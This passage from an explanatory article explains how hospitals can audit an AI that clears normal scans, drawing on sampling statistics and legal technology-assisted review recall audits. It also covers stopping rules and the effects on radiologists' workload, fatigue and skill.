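Suppose auditors read a random 600 of the 6,000 scans the AI cleared. If 1 cleared scan in 2,000 shows disease, the chance that the sample contains no misses is (1 − 1/2,000)^600, or 74%. An audit of this size will often find nothing even if the AI has become much worse.

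| True rate among cleared scans | Misses in 6,000 | Chance that the audit finds none | Chance that it finds two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 3 | 74% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 55% | 12% |
| 1 in 200 | 30 | 5% | 80% |

A shortcut known as the rule of three gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean audit. If n scans contain no miss, the true rate is probably below 3 / n, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the true rate. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) cites a 1983 medical paper on the same problem, which has the apt title *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

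After 600 clean scans, the miss rate could still be as high as 1 in 200, which would mean 30 misses in 6,000 cleared scans, or half of the 60 diseased patients. After 3,000 clean scans, it could be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 6 misses. To show that the rate is below 1 in 2,000, the hospital would need 6,000 clean scans, as many as the AI cleared. It can combine audits from several months, provided that the software, the machines and the patients have not changed. It should also expect to find a miss eventually, since 3,000 scans have a 78% chance of including at least one even if the true rate is 1 in 2,000. After a single miss in n audited scans, the upper limit on the rate rises from 3 / n to about 4.7 / n.

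These figures assume that the auditor notices every case of disease. The hospital can check this by mixing in scans with known disease. If the auditor finds the disease in 16 of 20 such scans, they probably catch about 80% of the AI's misses too.

### How lawyers audit documents that nobody reads

Lawyers have dealt with the same problem for more than a decade. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that fit the other side's requests, known as responsive documents, and may have to search millions of emails to find them. In technology-assisted review, software ranks the documents by how likely they are to be responsive. Lawyers read from the top, and the software learns from their decisions as they go. The lawyers stop at a cut-off and leave the rest unread.

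A federal judge in New York accepted this kind of review in 2012 for use "in appropriate cases", according to *Generative AI*, a page by Decover, which sells review software. Courts have since approved detailed audits. For example, the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018) requires an expert lawyer to judge 3,000 documents drawn from three piles, without knowing which pile each came from. The order then estimates recall, the legal term for sensitivity, as follows.

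Recall = found / (found + wrongly rejected + never read)

Each term is the estimated number of responsive documents in a pile, which is the pile's size multiplied by the responsive share of its sample. The sample sizes in the table come from the order, and the other figures are invented.

| Pile | Documents | Sample | Responsive in the sample | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 40,000 | 500 | 450 | 36,000 |
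| Read and rejected | 60,000 | 500 | 25 | 3,000 |
| Never read | 900,000 | 2,000 | 16 | 7,200 |

Recall is 36,000 / 46,200, or 78%. Only 0.8% of the unread sample was responsive, but the unread pile is so large that it contains most of what the review missed. The 16 responsive documents in that sample could plausibly represent anywhere from 4,100 to 11,700 in the whole pile, which puts recall between about 71% and 84%. A later order from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), bases the sample size on the required precision. The audit must estimate recall to within 3 percentage points, unless that would take more than 2,500 documents from the rejected pile.

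Both orders treat recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with a good review, but neither makes it a pass mark. The two sides also look at what the review missed. If the missed documents are important and new, the search continues and the audit may have to be repeated. Lawyers can accept a level of recall that would be alarming in cancer screening because many missed emails only duplicate others. Hospitals could still copy the practice of showing the audit results to the side that would suffer from a miss.

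The formula works less well for rare diseases. In the hospital's audit of 600 scans, each miss found represents 10 in the cleared pile. The estimated sensitivity can therefore be 100% (no misses), 85% (one) or 74% (two), but never the true 95%.

### Language models and disagreement among auditors

Large language models can now sort legal documents from a written description of what counts as responsive. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave used 45,004 documents about opioids to compare one such tool with a 24-person team working with older ranking software. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the language model found 88% of the responsive documents and the team found 64%.

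In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) argue that this comparison is unfair because the team's reviewers could reject documents that their software had picked, while nobody filtered the language model's choices. The language model's lead disappears when both tools work under the same rule.

| Who has the final say | Language model's recall | Older software's recall |
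|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software | 88% | 97.2% |

The 97.2% is less impressive than it looks because the older software had selected about three-quarters of all the documents. Cormack and Grossman also report that their own method matched the language model after learning from 2,000 reviewers' decisions. They have a stake in that result, and all of these figures rest on 73 documents that one expert judged responsive. But they identify a real weakness in the language model as a sorting tool. It gave only two usable cut-offs, one strict and one liberal, so lawyers could not adjust it to the number of misses they would accept.

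The reanalysis also shows how much an audit's result depends on the auditor. The reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so with the reviewers deciding which documents were responsive, no software could have scored much above 66%. In earlier research, even the same expert made different decisions when judging the same documents twice. Hospitals have less of this problem, because a biopsy or a later diagnosis can often settle who was right.

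### Finding more misses with the same effort

Most scans with missed disease probably score just below the cut-off, so auditors should read more scans from that range. If 2 of the hospital's 3 misses are among the 1,000 highest-scoring cleared scans, auditors who take their 600 scans from that group have an 84% chance of finding at least one miss, compared with 27% if they choose 600 at random from all cleared scans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Pretrial Order No. 44* uses a similar sample of 900 documents from the 250,000 that scored highest below the cut-off, although that sample was meant for retraining the software.

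Sampling only near the cut-off would overlook the third miss, a scan the AI cleared with confidence. The hospital could instead read 450 scans near the cut-off and 150 of the other 5,000. To estimate the total number of misses, it would count each miss found near the cut-off as about 2 and each miss found among the others as about 33.

The scores of the 57 diseased scans that radiologists read can show, without any extra reading, that more disease may be going unread. If 5 of these scans usually score just above the cut-off and that number rises to 12, more diseased scans are probably scoring below it too.

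The most complete check is to match the list of cleared patients against later diagnoses, which covers all 6,000 patients and requires no extra reading at first. Blum and colleagues used a regional cancer registry this way and found 15 cancers diagnosed within a year of a normal screen. Some tumours will have been invisible at the time, so radiologists need to look at the old scans again. These should be mixed with scans of healthy patients, because people find a tumour more easily when they know it is there. A hospital may wait years for the results, so it also needs the audits as an early warning.

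### Deciding in advance what stops the system

A hospital's managers should write down the stopping rules before going live, because they will be tempted to explain away bad signs once the hospital depends on the time the AI saves. For the example, the rules might be these.

- Return to full human reading if an audit of 600 random scans finds two or more misses. An AI that works as expected would trigger this rule by chance in about 4% of audits.
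- Investigate on the same day if a machine's share of cleared scans leaves its usual range. With 200 scans a day, the AI should clear about 120, and chance alone would rarely take the number below 100 or above 140.
- Stop clearing scans from any machine that has new hardware or image-processing software until the AI has passed a new silent trial on it.

The second rule needs limits based on the silent trial, because the mix of patients also changes. In London, results varied greatly from week to week, which made a real decline hard to recognise. The first rule would usually miss a doubling of the error rate, so it protects patients only against a serious failure.

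After a software update, the hospital can rerun a fixed set of old scans with known outcomes and compare the new version's misses with the old one's, which takes hours instead of months. This check doesn't work for a new scanner, because the old scans come from the old machine.

A stopping rule also requires a named person with the authority to apply it, and enough radiologists to read the 6,000 scans that would come back to them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor and retire AI in routine practice. These rules are therefore based more on arithmetic and common sense than on evidence that they work.

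### Effects on the people who read the rest

In the example, prevalence among the 4,000 scans left to radiologists is 1.4%, up from 0.6%. That may help them, because people tend to overlook what they rarely see. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that mammogram readers missed cancers at 1% prevalence that they found at 50%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage search in which lowering prevalence from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets missed. The change in the example is much smaller, so any benefit is probably small.

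An auditor who reads a batch of cleared scans, by contrast, will expect to find nothing, because only 1 in 2,000 shows disease. The hospital should therefore mix the audit scans into ordinary work without labelling them, as the courts do with documents.

The remaining scans also take longer to read. At PRAIM's median times, 16 seconds for scans tagged normal and 30 seconds for the others, reading all 10,000 scans would take 60 hours and reading only the remaining 4,000 would take 33. Clearing 60% of the scans would save about 44% of the reading time. The average time per scan would rise from 22 to 30 seconds, so a manager who kept the old hourly target would force radiologists to rush the hardest scans.

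Evidence on fatigue is indirect. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists' specificity fell during the morning, but those radiologists were reading an ordinary mix of scans. A batch without easy cases could tire radiologists faster, or the smaller number of scans could leave them fresher.

The evidence on loss of skill conflicts. It comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use AI to spot polyps. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. In colonoscopies without AI, they found adenomas, a type of polyp, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Each period lasted only three months, and differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

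Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The seven less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but showed no lasting gain or loss after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The study is too small to rule out harm. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after losing the AI.

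Both studies concern doctors working with AI help, whereas clearing takes normal cases away from doctors altogether. The greater risk may be to trainees, who need to see many healthy scans to learn how much normal anatomy varies. Trainees could get some of that practice by reading some of the audit scans, with an experienced radiologist reading the same ones.
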